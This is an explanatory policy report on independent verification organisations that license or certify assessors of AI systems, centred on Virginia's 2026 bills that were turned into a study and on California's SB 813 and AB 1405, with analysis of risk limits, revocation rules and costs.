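# Independent verification organisations for AI: how they are overseen and what their assessments can establish

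## What an independent verification organisation is

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body outside the AI industry that a government licenses or recognises to check whether AI models or applications meet safety standards. Suppose a company offers a chatbot to teenagers, and the authorities fear it will encourage some of them to harm themselves. An IVO licensed for that risk has already set out in writing how rare harmful replies must be, how it will measure them, and which safeguards the company must have, such as a clear route to human help. It runs test conversations with the chatbot, reads the company's incident records and checks that the safeguards exist. If the chatbot stays within the limit, the IVO verifies it for self-harm risk only. It then monitors the chatbot, prescribes corrections when something goes wrong, and withdraws the verification if the company does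 not make them.

These steps follow the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026), where the limit is called an "acceptable level of risk" and the safeguards "mitigation requirements". The bill would have licensed IVOs, but legislators replaced the licensing scheme with a study. Fathom, an American nonprofit that promotes IVOs, has rehearsed a similar case. Its *Behind the Scenes of an Independent Verification Organization (IVO)* describes a day when specialists in machine learning, tort law, mental health and other fields acted out the verification process, once for self-harm material and once for insecure computer code.

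### Who checks, and what kind of check it is

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a third-party assessor that a government has recognised. A third-party assessor is neither the maker of a product nor its customer. It may examine an AI developer, which builds a model or application, or a deployer, which uses a system or offers it to others. The simplest check is the one a maker runs on its own product, as when a developer's "red team" tries to provoke a model into harmful output before release. Customers can also check what they buy. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) gives the example of Nike, Apple and Walmart, which write workplace and environmental standards into their supply contracts and monitor whether suppliers keep to them. A hospital that tries out a diagnostic model before buying it is also running a customer's check.

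The terms for what assessors do are easy to confuse. An evaluation is a test of what a model or application does. In 2023, for example, Anthropic hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to test whether its systems could speed up work on biological weapons (Hadfield and Clark, 2023, *Regulatory Markets*). An audit is a check of records, practices or claims against stated criteria, such as an accounting firm's review of a company's books. Verification is the assessor's finding that a named system meets named requirements for named risks, like the finding about the teenagers' chatbot. Certification is a formal written statement, issued for a set period, that something conforms to a standard. One example is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes it as part of a new package with an established type of security audit and quarterly retesting.

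Accreditation and licensing apply to the assessor and do not show whether a given AI system is safe. An assessor is accredited when a higher body recognises it as competent to do a certain kind of work. The auditors of American public companies must be accredited by an independent board under government oversight. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) presents this as a precedent for AI. A licence is a government's permission to do the work at all, and anyone who works without one faces a penalty, as an unlicensed doctor does.

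Of these distinctions, the one between an audit and an evaluation probably matters most in practice. A developer can follow its own safety plan exactly and still release a dangerous model because the plan was poor. Supporters of IVOs disagree about which of the two an IVO should do. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026) calls for IVOs to examine the models themselves, using their own tools, and compares the work to a crash test. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* (October 2026) compares IVOs to accounting firms, with IVOs confirming that a developer is following the law and its safety protocols. Both groups would call the result verification, but a buyer would learn different things from each.

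### From the licence to the people who rely on it

Every version of independent verification follows the same sequence. A public authority approves an assessor, the assessor examines a developer or deployer and issues a verdict, and courts, buyers, insurers and the public act on that verdict. A fault in an early step carries through to the later ones.

Before the authority can admit an assessor, it must decide what outcome it wants and what counts as competence and independence. AI companies and the White House skipped this step in an accord of 29 September 2026, under which developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai, who runs Schellman, points out that the accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Schellman sells accredited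 assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but her point still holds. Without a test for admission, the developer's contract with the assessor determines what "independent" means.

The examination requires an assessor who can measure the risk in question and is free to report bad news. Licensing can ensure both, especially if the licence covers only risks for which the assessor has a credible method. But licensing cannot give the assessor access to the model or the company's records, and an assessor with no right to see them can examine only what the company chooses to show.

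The verdict can cover only what was examined. In Desai's example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope, finds nothing wrong and issues a favourable report. Customers read the report as an endorsement of the whole system, although nobody has lied. A verdict is much harder to misread in this way if it specifies the version of the system, the risks examined and what was left out.

The people who rely on a verdict need different things from it. A court needs to know which requirements a product met and when. Connecticut authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs in 2026, and verification there will give a company supporting evidence in private civil suits, according to Fathom. An insurer needs to know whether safeguards are real. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes much of insurers' reluctance to cover AI to their inability to see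 which models their clients run or whether the risk controls that clients claim exist, which leaves them unable to price the risk. Corporate buyers can ask for the full report. Members of the public will usually see only the word "verified", so they depend the most on the steps that led to the verdict.

### Regulatory markets

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI when they first proposed it and is now at Anthropic. Hadfield had described a general model of licensed private regulators in her 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. She and Clark applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint, and the law journal *Jurimetrics* published their fuller account in 2026.

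Hadfield and Clark start from two failures. The first is the "technical deficit": legislatures and agencies struggle to turn a goal such as safety into precise requirements for systems whose behaviour even their designers find hard to predict. Governments have responded by relying on private standards bodies, which creates a "democratic deficit" because most of the experts on these bodies' committees work for the companies that will adopt the standards. This did little harm when engineers were writing standards for steam boilers, because everyone agreed that boilers should not explode. It is harder to defend for standards on discrimination. The International Organization for Standardization published a technical report in 2021 with statistical measures of bias in AI systems, but people disagree about what makes a hiring decision unfair, and in the rest of the economy they settle such disagreements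 through legislation and courts.

They propose dividing the job between government and private regulators. The government sets the outcome, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle. Private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits, devise methods for achieving it and get a licence by showing that those methods work. Developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and can switch. Regulators therefore compete on cost and efficiency. They are not meant to compete on how much safety they deliver, because the licence sets a minimum, which the government enforces using its own measurements. For example, it could track whether the cars under one regulator's supervision crash more often than the rest. A regulator that falls short risks losing its licence.

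Hadfield and Clark illustrate this with the risk that someone uses an advanced model to make a biological weapon. In their example, the government announces when it will start licensing red-teaming companies and sets a deadline for developers to have a contract with one. It appoints an expert group, which judges each applicant against the broad principle that its testing "warrants high confidence that a model is not vulnerable" to attempts by non-state actors to extract help with listed toxins. The group decides what "high confidence" means, re-examines licence holders often at first, and adds more specific requirements or metrics as the science improves. A testing company could also seek licences in several countries, each with its own required outcomes, so that a developer might satisfy all of them through one company.

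Fathom arrived at the idea slightly differently. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, had argued for a version he called "private governance" and compared to bank supervision. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* credits Fathom with turning it into model legislation. In an early paper, Fathom called the bodies "multi-stakeholder regulatory organizations" and proposed that state attorneys general license them. By 2025 it was calling them IVOs. Fathom's work is still closely linked to the original proposal. Hadfield gave the keynote at the February 2026 workshop covered in Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*.

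The two designs still differ in how much they require of developers. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators can impose requirements and collect fines, and developers covered by the scheme cannot opt out. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme. In return for taking part, companies get a seal of approval and, if a state chooses to grant it, some protection against tort claims, the civil suits that injured people bring. By June 2026, Fathom wanted assessment to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system, but voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property.

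Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. It is still an advocate, and it is helping to build the field it describes. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists Fathom among the funders of AVERI, an institute that campaigns for independent audits of the most advanced models.

### The case for it, and the first objection

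Supporters of IVOs point to expertise, speed and conflicts of interest. On expertise, Hadfield and Clark go further than the common complaint that governments cannot match AI companies' salaries. They think developing good methods for checking AI will take expensive research, much of it using AI, and that investors will pay for it only if there is a market for the results. Fathom cites Underwriters Laboratories as a precedent, a company that tested and certified consumer products such as smoke alarms in the twentieth century. On speed, an IVO could change a test as soon as a new model made it useless, while a legislature would have to amend a statute.

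The argument that outside assessment reduces conflicts of interest is the easiest to accept, at least when the alternative is self-assessment. The Federation of American Scientists observes that nobody would trust a carmaker's own word on crash safety, yet AI safety claims still rest on tests run by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they pick. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) is more guarded. It says outside assessment "could" reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain notoriously difficult to build, so even independent assessors may lack good tests.

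The argument from expertise also has a limit, which Hadfield and Clark concede. A government that cannot judge AI systems will have trouble judging the people who judge them. Overseeing perhaps five or ten private regulators would take less work than overseeing a thousand companies, but the government would still have to hire technical staff who could tell a good method from a bad one.

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, elected governments, or agencies answerable to them, decide what counts as safe enough. The private regulator chooses only the method for achieving that level of safety, and they can take away its licence. This arrangement is meant to answer the common objection that private bodies should not decide how much danger the public bears, which Hadfield and Clark themselves raise against standards bodies.

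The strength of this answer depends on what the government writes down. If it sets a maximum accident rate, the government has clearly made the political choice itself. If it sets a principle such as "high confidence", whoever interprets the phrase makes much of that choice, though in the bioweapons example that is at least a panel the government appoints. Under Virginia's original bill, each applicant would have drafted its own definition of acceptable risk for a state agency to approve. The answer also fails if the government stops paying attention, which Hadfield and Clark say happened with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and with the oversight of Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes. They accept that their model cannot make up for a lack of political will. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly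 built system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

### Regulating assessors and obliging developers

Setting rules for assessors is separate from requiring developers to undergo assessment, though public discussion often conflates the two. California's SB 813 does not require developers to hire an IVO, but a state agency must certify IVOs by January 2028, as Stan (2026) reported in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Illinois requires the developers of the most advanced models to commission an independent audit every year, but it does not license the auditors.

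Rules for assessors alone may produce a list of well-qualified bodies with few customers, and the developers who do come forward are likely to be those most confident of passing. Requiring developers to be assessed guarantees customers, but developers can choose the least demanding assessor they can find unless the law also sets out who is qualified to do the work. Hadfield and Clark's proposal needs both a licence, which sets a minimum standard for assessors, and a duty on developers to buy their services, which ensures demand. Fathom's voluntary tier has no such duty and relies on courts, insurers and buyers to give companies a reason to seek assessment.

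## Virginia's study law and the licensing scheme it replaced

Virginia does not license IVOs, but two acts of 2026 direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), a standing body of the state legislature, to study the idea and report by 1 November 2026. Chapter 425 began as House Bill 797 (HB 797), and Chapter 426 began as Senate Bill 384 (SB 384). The Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) contains the text of Chapter 425, and the Assembly's *Chapter 426* contains the same text. Neither act gives any agency power over AI companies or their assessors.

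JCOTS must evaluate the "feasibility and impact" of a framework for IVOs. In doing so it has to consider six matters:

1. the nature and size of the risks from AI models and applications deployed in Virginia;
2. whether identifiable and measurable metrics exist for levels of risk;
3. existing standards for the technical, operational and other mitigation requirements that apply to developers and deployers;
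4. the methods and sources that people now use to judge whether those requirements work;
5. how other states assess whether AI models and applications follow industry standards;
6. what it would cost the state to develop and run a framework.

If JCOTS recommends a framework, it must also say whether a licensing scheme for IVOs is feasible and whether the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) or another state agency could run one.

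Like the licensing bills, the study covers only standards for preventing personal injury and property damage. That scope includes a chatbot that encourages self-harm but not a hiring tool that turns away qualified women, although Hadfield and Clark used unfair hiring as a main example of a question that private standards bodies should not settle alone. The list also leaves out several of the hardest choices in designing a scheme: who should decide how much risk is acceptable, who should pay the assessor, whether any developer should have to seek verification, and what legal effect a verification should have in court. JCOTS could consider these under the broad heading of feasibility and impact, but it does not have to.

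A budget amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provides $25,000 for the study. The commission planned to contract with a university to support the research, according to the papers for its 6 May meeting, which open with JCOTS's *Electronic Participation Policy* (2026). The papers list only one meeting between August and the deadline, on 8 October. The August agenda (JCOTS, 2026) includes companion chatbots but not IVOs.

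By early December 2026, no published copy of the JCOTS report had been found, nor had a bill to license IVOs in the 2027 session. Delegate Cliff Hayes said in October that Virginia will regulate AI in 2027, according to Kutner (2026) in *Delegate*. Several lawmakers from the southwest of the state also expected action, as Dickens (2026) reported in *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government*. Neither forecast is specific to IVOs. Hayes, who sponsored the licensing bill, HB 797, also chairs JCOTS, which must judge whether licensing is a good idea.

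### How the bills became a study

Hayes and Senator Angelia Williams Graves filed their licensing bills on 13 January 2026. The two were nearly identical, but the definitions in the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) excluded AI systems that a company was still using for development, prototyping or research before release. The Senate bill, SB 384, had no such exclusion, so an IVO could have verified a model before its launch. On 2 February a House committee adopted the Senate bill's definitions, which removed the exclusion.

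The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), published on 26 January, estimated that HB 797 would cost $1 million to set up the programme, plus $860,000 in the 2027 fiscal year, rising to $1,396,800 by 2031. The $860,000 covered $300,000 for two members of staff, $60,000 for a 12-member advisory council, and $500,000 to review 20 medium- and high-risk uses of AI at about $25,000 each. The legislature later gave JCOTS about $25,000, the estimated cost of one such review, to study the entire framework.

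Most of that $500,000 seems to have little to do with licensing assessors. The statement describes "current IVO cases in the Commonwealth", although Virginia had no IVOs, and then ties the money to VITA's AI registry, where state agencies submit their own AI projects for approval. The rest of the forecast supports this reading. If the $500,000 grows by 20% a year, the growth in cases that VITA reported, and the other $360,000 stays flat, the totals match the department's figures exactly in every year to 2031. Licensing assessors may therefore have cost about $360,000 a year after the start-up money, well under half of the figure that legislators saw.

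On 4 February the Senate Finance and Appropriations Committee replaced the licensing scheme in SB 384 with the study. The substitute text published by the Virginia General Assembly gives no reason for the change. The most likely reason is cost, since a finance committee made the change nine days after the estimate, though the estimate was formally for the House bill.

The House kept the licensing scheme for longer. Its Appropriations Committee voted 22–0 for a version of HB 797 that seems designed to limit what the scheme could cost the state. Under the Virginia General Assembly's text, VITA "may, but is not required to" license anyone. Nobody could sue the state, VITA or the advisory council over a licensing decision, or over injuries from an AI system, whether or not an IVO had verified the system. VITA could also accept private gifts and grants from any donor to pay for the programme,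 so AI companies could have helped fund the agency that was supposed to check whether assessors were independent of those companies.

The House passed a licensing bill by 79 votes to 19 on 16 February, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). This was probably the Appropriations version, because the summary on the tracking site BillTrack50 includes the words "may, but is not required to". A Senate committee then replaced the licensing scheme with the study, and the Senate passed the bill 40–0 on 9 March. The House agreed the next day by 84 votes to 14, and eight of the 19 delegates who had opposed licensing voted for the study. The governor approved both bills on 8 April, and HB 797 took effect on 1 July.

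### The plan an applicant would have filed

If JCOTS recommends licensing, SB 384 as introduced is the obvious starting point for a new bill. To see how it would have worked, suppose an assessor wants to verify companion chatbots, which people talk to as they might to a friend or partner. It seeks a licence for one risk, that a chatbot gives a harmful reply to a user at risk of self-harm, and proposes a limit of 1 harmful reply in 10,000 such conversations.

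The assessor applies to VITA with a plan. Under the bill from the Virginia General Assembly, the plan must define the acceptable level of each risk, name the metrics, give a target for each metric with the data behind it, and set out a procedure for checking that verified systems keep meeting the targets. In the example, the acceptable level is the limit of 1 in 10,000. That limit means little until the assessor defines an at-risk conversation and a harmful reply. If only explicit instructions for self-harm count as harmful, a chatbot could agree with a desperate user that nobody would miss her and still pass. The assessor might have two clinicians grade each reply and a third settle disagreements. Checking a limit this low would also take tens of thousands of graded conversations.

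The metrics also had to show whether the acceptable level "produces beneficial outcomes". A count of harmful replies cannot show that, because a harmful reply does not always injure the user. The assessor would need more direct evidence of what happens to users, such as reports of self-harm after a conversation or the share of at-risk users who contact a crisis line. Such evidence is hard to get because a company may never learn what a user did after closing the app.

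The mitigation requirements had to cover the time before and after a system's development. For the chatbot, these could include a second program that watches for signs of a crisis, a prominent link to human help, and staff who review flagged conversations. The plan had to explain how the assessor would judge whether each measure worked and check that the company had adopted it. The assessor also had to describe how it would review the company's governance policies, whistleblower protections and staff training. The bill therefore called for an audit of the company as well as an evaluation of its product.

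The plan must also require the company to disclose incidents and risks detected after verification, including risks from fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a model's behaviour. It must include a procedure for corrective action. For example, if a routine check of 20,000 at-risk conversations found eight harmful replies, four times the permitted rate, the assessor might give the company two weeks to repair its crisis filter and then test the chatbot again. The assessor must withdraw the verification if the company does not make the repair, breaks its own governance policies or stops cooperating with monitoring.

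The remaining items cover the applicant's staff qualifications, governance, funding sources, policies for staying independent, and plans for coordinating with state and federal authorities.

### What VITA would have decided and watched

VITA could license an assessor for only those risks that its plan adequately addressed. Suppose the chatbot assessor also wants to verify that users do not become emotionally dependent, but offers no credible way to measure dependence. VITA could grant the licence for self-harm and refuse it for dependence. The licence would name the risk and could also name a market segment, such as chatbots for adults. Licensing by risk is one of the better features of the bill, since it stops an assessor from using a good method for one risk to gain authority over another.

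An applicant also had to show "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which the bill does not define. VITA's head, the state's chief information officer, was to write the detailed rules, which had to cover conflicts of interest, reports on funding and revenue, and self-audits of the assessor's board. They would have had to settle whether an assessor that depends on fees from chatbot companies is independent of them. The bill also defined a "security vendor", an outside firm that an IVO or a developer hires to test a system, but it set no requirements for these firms. Unless the rules added some, an IVO could have met the independence test and then hired a red-teaming firm that earned most of its income from the company the IVO was examining.

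The bill was stricter with the people who would advise VITA. An Artificial Intelligence Safety Advisory Council of up to 12 members would have helped license and audit IVOs. Its members could not work for an AI developer or deployer, or own a stake in any company for which developing or deploying AI was a significant part of the business. For a year after leaving the council, they could not take a job with an AI firm or IVO. All had to be qualified to assess IVO plans, and they would have received expenses but no pay. Probably few people understand AI testing well enough to judge a plan, have no financial tie to the industry and will work for free. The council mattered a great deal because VITA expected to add only two staff, who would also have had to update the registry of state AI projects.

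A licensed IVO would have to send VITA an annual report, and VITA would have to publish a redacted version online. The report would list the verified systems and describe the IVO's methods, its resources, and any change in funding or governance that affected its independence. It would also describe serious risks that the IVO had noticed outside the scope of its licence. This is useful because an assessor checking for self-harm might be the first outsider to see that a chatbot also gives dangerous medical advice. But the IVO could describe such risks only in anonymised form, and it would report assessment results only in aggregate. A parent could find out that a chatbot was verified but not how close it had come to the limit. The report also would not name the chatbots that had failed or lost their verification.

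IVOs would have had to keep the documents behind each assessment for ten years. VITA could have used them to reconstruct, years later, how an IVO reached a doubtful verdict. The documents could also have mattered in lawsuits, which often begin years after an injury.

VITA had to revoke an IVO's licence if it found any one of the following:

1. The IVO's plan was materially misleading or inaccurate.
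2. The IVO had departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, for example by neglecting to monitor verified systems.
3. A material change had compromised the IVO's independence from the AI industry.
4. New technology had made the IVO's methods obsolete for the risk in its licence.
5. A verified model or application had caused material harm of the type that the IVO's acceptable level of risk was meant to prevent.

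If the public interest required it, VITA could let the IVO fix the problem before it lost the licence.

### The applicant's own limit

Fathom describes the IVO model as one in which government sets "outcome-based safety standards". Under SB 384, the applicant instead proposed the acceptable level of risk, and VITA approved or refused the plan. VITA had to decide whether the plan would reduce a risk to an acceptable level, "including as defined by the metrics the applicant proposes". This wording leaves unclear whether VITA could refuse a limit it considered too lax, or could check only whether the plan would achieve the applicant's chosen limit. On the second reading, a limit of 1 harmful reply in 100 would pass if the methods reliably achieved it. The word "including" favours the first reading, but even on that reading the bill gives VITA no standard for judging whether a limit is too lax.

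Suppose a second assessor gets a licence with a limit of 1 in 1,000. For a chatbot with 2 million at-risk conversations a year, the first assessor's limit allows 200 harmful replies and the second's allows 2,000. Both assessors would call the chatbot verified, and the company could choose between them. Hadfield and Clark's design avoids this problem because the government sets one outcome for everybody.

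There is a reasonable argument for letting applicants propose risk limits first. Nobody knows the right limit for a companion chatbot, and VITA is badly placed to invent one. Specialists would have to defend their proposals, and VITA could compare several before approving any. A good scheme might start this way and then set a common limit. VITA may have had the power to set one, since its chief information officer could require additional plan elements where acceptable levels of risk called for them. But the bill did not require VITA to do so, and the first limit it approved would have been hard to tighten once companies had built their products around it.

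### Changing the plan after the licence

A licensed IVO could change its benchmarks, audit methods, technical requirements or "any other element" of its plan to use better technology, correct known problems or make verification more effective. As introduced, SB 384 did not require the IVO to tell VITA about the changes. The freedom to make changes gives IVOs the speed that their supporters value.

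A change of method can also move the limit. Suppose the chatbot assessor adopts a better grading program, which finds three times as many harmful replies in the same conversations because the old one missed subtle cases. Products that used to pass now fail. The assessor raises its limit from 1 to 3 in 10,000 and says it has only recalibrated the scale. That may be true, but an assessor that wanted to keep its clients would do and say the same. Telling the two cases apart would require running both grading programs on the same conversations, and the original bill didn't assign anyone to do that.

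The Senate technology committee's substitute of 28 January, published by the Virginia General Assembly, addressed the gap by requiring the IVO to notify VITA in writing of any change that could reasonably affect the level of risk and explain why it thought the change would improve safety. VITA then had 180 days to reject all or part of the change. If VITA rejected a change, or if the change showed that verified systems might no longer be safe enough, the IVO had to consult VITA on whether to reassess them and then withdraw or restrict verifications as needed. The House's technology committee copied these provisions into its 2 February substitute for HB 797, also published by the General Assembly.

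This was an improvement, but the IVO could apply the new limit without waiting for an answer and had to stop only if VITA objected. A chatbot with 2 million at-risk conversations a year has almost 1 million in 180 days. If the recalibration actually loosened the limit, the chatbot could give about 300 harmful replies in that time and stay verified, compared with about 100 under the old limit. A better rule would let an IVO improve its tests immediately but require approval before any change to the acceptable level.

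### Harm within the limit

The fifth ground for revocation conflicts with the idea of an acceptable level of risk. A limit above zero means some harm will happen even when everyone does their job properly. Yet the bill required VITA to revoke the licence if a verified system caused material harm of the relevant type, and did not require the harm to exceed the limit.

If the chatbot with 2 million at-risk conversations a year gives exactly the 200 harmful replies that the limit allows, and 1 harmful reply in 1,000 leads to a serious injury, the expected number of injuries is 0.2 a year. If injuries happen independently of each other, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. An IVO that has verified ten such chatbots should expect two injuries a year, and its chance of at least one is about 86%, so it would probably lose its licence in the first year even if it had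 made no mistakes.

These numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The more people use the systems that an IVO has verified, the more likely it is to lose its licence. With ten clients of this size, it would need a limit of 1 in 100,000 to bring its own risk back down to 18%. The rule therefore rewards IVOs for verifying products with few users and avoiding popular ones, where verification could do the most good. It also gives an IVO a reason to argue that an injury had some other cause, when the public needs the IVO to investigate.

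The provision would be a better deterrent if VITA compared harm with the approved limit and revoked the licence when injuries clearly exceeded what the limit implied. VITA could already act against a careless IVO under the second ground, for departing from its plan. Supporters of the provision could argue that an assessor will test carefully and avoid proposing a lax limit if it stands to lose its business when somebody gets hurt. VITA could also soften the rule by letting the IVO fix the problem first, and a court might decide that harm within an approved limit is not "material". These arguments have some force, but an honest assessor's survival would still depend on official discretion. Every licensing version of the two bills kept the fifth ground as first drafted.

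### A voluntary scheme with no reward

SB 384 never required a developer or deployer to seek verification, and the substitute of 28 January stated this explicitly. The bill also offered nothing in return for verification, and no version of the Virginia bills included the protection against injury claims that Fathom suggests for its voluntary scheme. A chatbot company would have sought verification only if it thought the label was worth the fees, the monitoring and the risk of publicly losing it. A company whose chatbot failed verification could have kept selling it or tried an IVO with a looser limit.

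As introduced, SB 384 required anyone who wanted to act as an IVO to get a licence, but it set no penalty for acting without one. It also defined an IVO as a body that VITA had licensed. A consultancy could probably have kept testing chatbots and selling reports as long as it did not call itself an IVO, so the licence would have worked mostly as a protected title.

Licence fees would have made this worse. The bill required VITA to set them high enough to cover its administrative costs. If those came to $360,000 a year and five IVOs held licences, each would owe $72,000 a year before it had tested anything. If the fees also had to cover the $500,000 for the AI projects, each would owe $172,000. An IVO could recover this only from companies that were not required to hire one. VITA did not expect any licence revenue in the first year, and the Department of Planning and Budget did not estimate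 how many assessors would apply.

Two other bills that the legislature sent to JCOTS in 2026, both summarised in its May papers, address the chatbot risk more directly. HB 635 would forbid anyone to operate a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. SB 796 would require companies to make reasonable efforts to alert emergency services or the police when they know that a user faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It would also let the attorney general and injured people sue. These duties would cover the careless companies that a voluntary scheme misses. But HB 635 requires only "reasonable efforts", and somebody still has to check whether a company's protocol works. A legislature could combine the two approaches by imposing the duty on every chatbot company and accepting an IVO's verification as evidence of compliance.

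### VITA's record on AI in state government

VITA has about 350 staff, who mainly provide computing, cybersecurity and purchasing for 65 state agencies, according to the briefing in the JCOTS papers. It also checks how those agencies use AI. VITA has never licensed private assessors, but its record of checking agencies' AI use is the best available evidence on whether it could run a licensing scheme.

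The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's watchdog, reported on AI on 13 October 2026. It found VITA "falling short" in its oversight, with unclear rules and no guidance on assessing risk, according to Mirshahi (2026) in *Virginia IT agency is 'falling short' in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*. Palmer (2026), in *JLARC report*, says state government needs risk-based criteria and timely updates to them. Dickens reported that JLARC also called for more expertise, both to regulate the state's own use of AI and to write AI laws. JLARC saw benefits in AI too, and suggested it could reduce errors in running the federal food assistance programme, according to Scott (2026) in *JLARC*.

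Virginia Mercury's *Virginia's artificial intelligence registry faces transparency challenges, study shows* (2025) reported that by the end of October 2025, VITA had approved 90 of the roughly 182 AI projects that agencies had submitted to its registry. It also described agencies' growing frustration with the registry. These figures alone do not show whether VITA was slow, careful or short of staff.

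JLARC's terms of reference, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), concentrate on how state agencies use and govern AI. They also cover which areas outside government might need state regulation, but they do not mention licensing assessors, so the report does not judge IVOs. The findings are still relevant to the second of the two further questions for JCOTS. To license the chatbot assessor, VITA would have to judge whether a limit of 1 in 10,000 is strict enough and whether the assessor's methods can measure it. That would be difficult for an agency that has not given its own colleagues guidance on assessing risk. VITA might manage with more money and specialist staff, but the 2026 plan for two new posts looks inadequate given JLARC's findings.

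Virginia's governors have also set up advisory bodies on AI. According to *Overview on the Virginia Information Technologies Agency (VITA) and AI* (Sarte, Jansson and Lesemann, 2025), Executive Order 30 of 2024 led to a task force that was to recommend standards and advise on agencies' pilot projects. Executive Order 22 also created a task force. Chapters 425 and 426 mention neither order. They assign the IVO study to JCOTS and leave it free to conclude that an agency other than VITA should issue the licences.

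## Other oversight regimes: California, Illinois, the US federal government and the European Union

Virginia's abandoned bills would have licensed assessors without requiring any company to use them. Other governments have taken different approaches to who admits the assessors, who must undergo assessment, what standard the assessors apply, who sees the result, and what happens after a failed assessment. California regulates the assessors, while Illinois regulates the developers. The US federal government wants to test models itself before release, under a framework it has not published. The European Union relies on private assessors for some products and gives its own officials power over the most capable models.

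### California: rules for assessors

CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on the same day. SB 813 creates a state designation for IVOs, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. SB 813 was approved on 9 September 2026, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill.

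By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency, which includes the Department of Technology, must write the application rules for IVOs, the criteria for designating them, and the procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The enacted text sets no date for the first designation, although Stan reported four days before the signing that the state had to certify IVOs by 1 January 2028.

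An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

California's law does not require anyone to say how much risk is acceptable. An IVO could accurately measure and report how often a chatbot gives harmful replies, and neither the IVO nor the state would have to decide whether that rate was too high. Under Virginia's scheme, the applicant would at least have proposed a limit for the state to approve.

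The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes an earlier version of the bill that would have created a seven-member commission with seats for AI businesses, academia, civil society, workers, the accountancy board and the attorney general. The commission would have published a "minimum compliance standard" and a more demanding "advanced safety standard". An IVO would have needed the ability to verify that a system's risk was appropriate to its purpose and to the people it affected. Fathom sponsored this version and technology trade associations opposed it. Legislators then removed the commission and both standards, and the Senate accepted the final text 37 to 0.

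The agency must now consider existing standards and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This arrangement comes close to the "democratic deficit" that Hadfield and Clark see in private standards bodies, although the groups only advise and the agency decides.

No developer has to hire an IVO. A company that hires one will get the results, but they may not be made public. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report with a summary of its methods and any relevant changes in its governance or funding. The report need not list the systems that the IVO assessed or give their results, whereas Virginia's bill would have required a public list of verified systems. If the agency takes all the time allowed for writing the rules, the earliest reports will arrive in 2029.

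An IVO could lose its designation for reasons including false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. SB 813 imposes no consequence on a system that does badly in an assessment. The law gives an audit some weight in court, but much less than an early version did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records that the early version created a presumption of reasonable care.

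AB 1405 does more to restrict who can work as an auditor. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. This is narrower than the general ban on unregistered AI audits that the Transparency Coalition describes. A firm that checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it must publish under California law would have to register. A red-teaming company that tests whether a model will help someone make a nerve agent could probably operate without registering, because it tests the model rather than the company's compliance.

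Registration is also easier to obtain than a licence. The auditor supplies its name, a short description of its services, any accreditations it holds, and a document that explains its procedures and the basis for claims about their reliability. The law does not make it pass a test of competence first. After registration, it must follow rules of conduct:

- Its staff must collectively have the skills for the audit.
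- It cannot audit a system or control that it helped design or run.
- It cannot assign someone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the company on the matter under audit.
- Its staff cannot seek a job with the company while they are auditing it.

The enacted law lets auditors take a job with a company immediately after giving it a favourable report, provided the two sides did not discuss the job during the audit. An earlier draft would also have required auditors to wait 12 months. The agency can adopt stricter standards, so it could add this waiting period. The state treats accountants who follow their own profession's rules as meeting most of these requirements, and the California Board of Accountancy handles complaints against them.

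The report goes to the company that commissioned the audit. It must set out the scope, the results, ways to fix any deficiencies, and the audit's limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. This content addresses Desai's worry that customers mistake narrow assessments for broad endorsements well, but only if customers see the report. The law does not require the company or the auditor to show it to anyone else.

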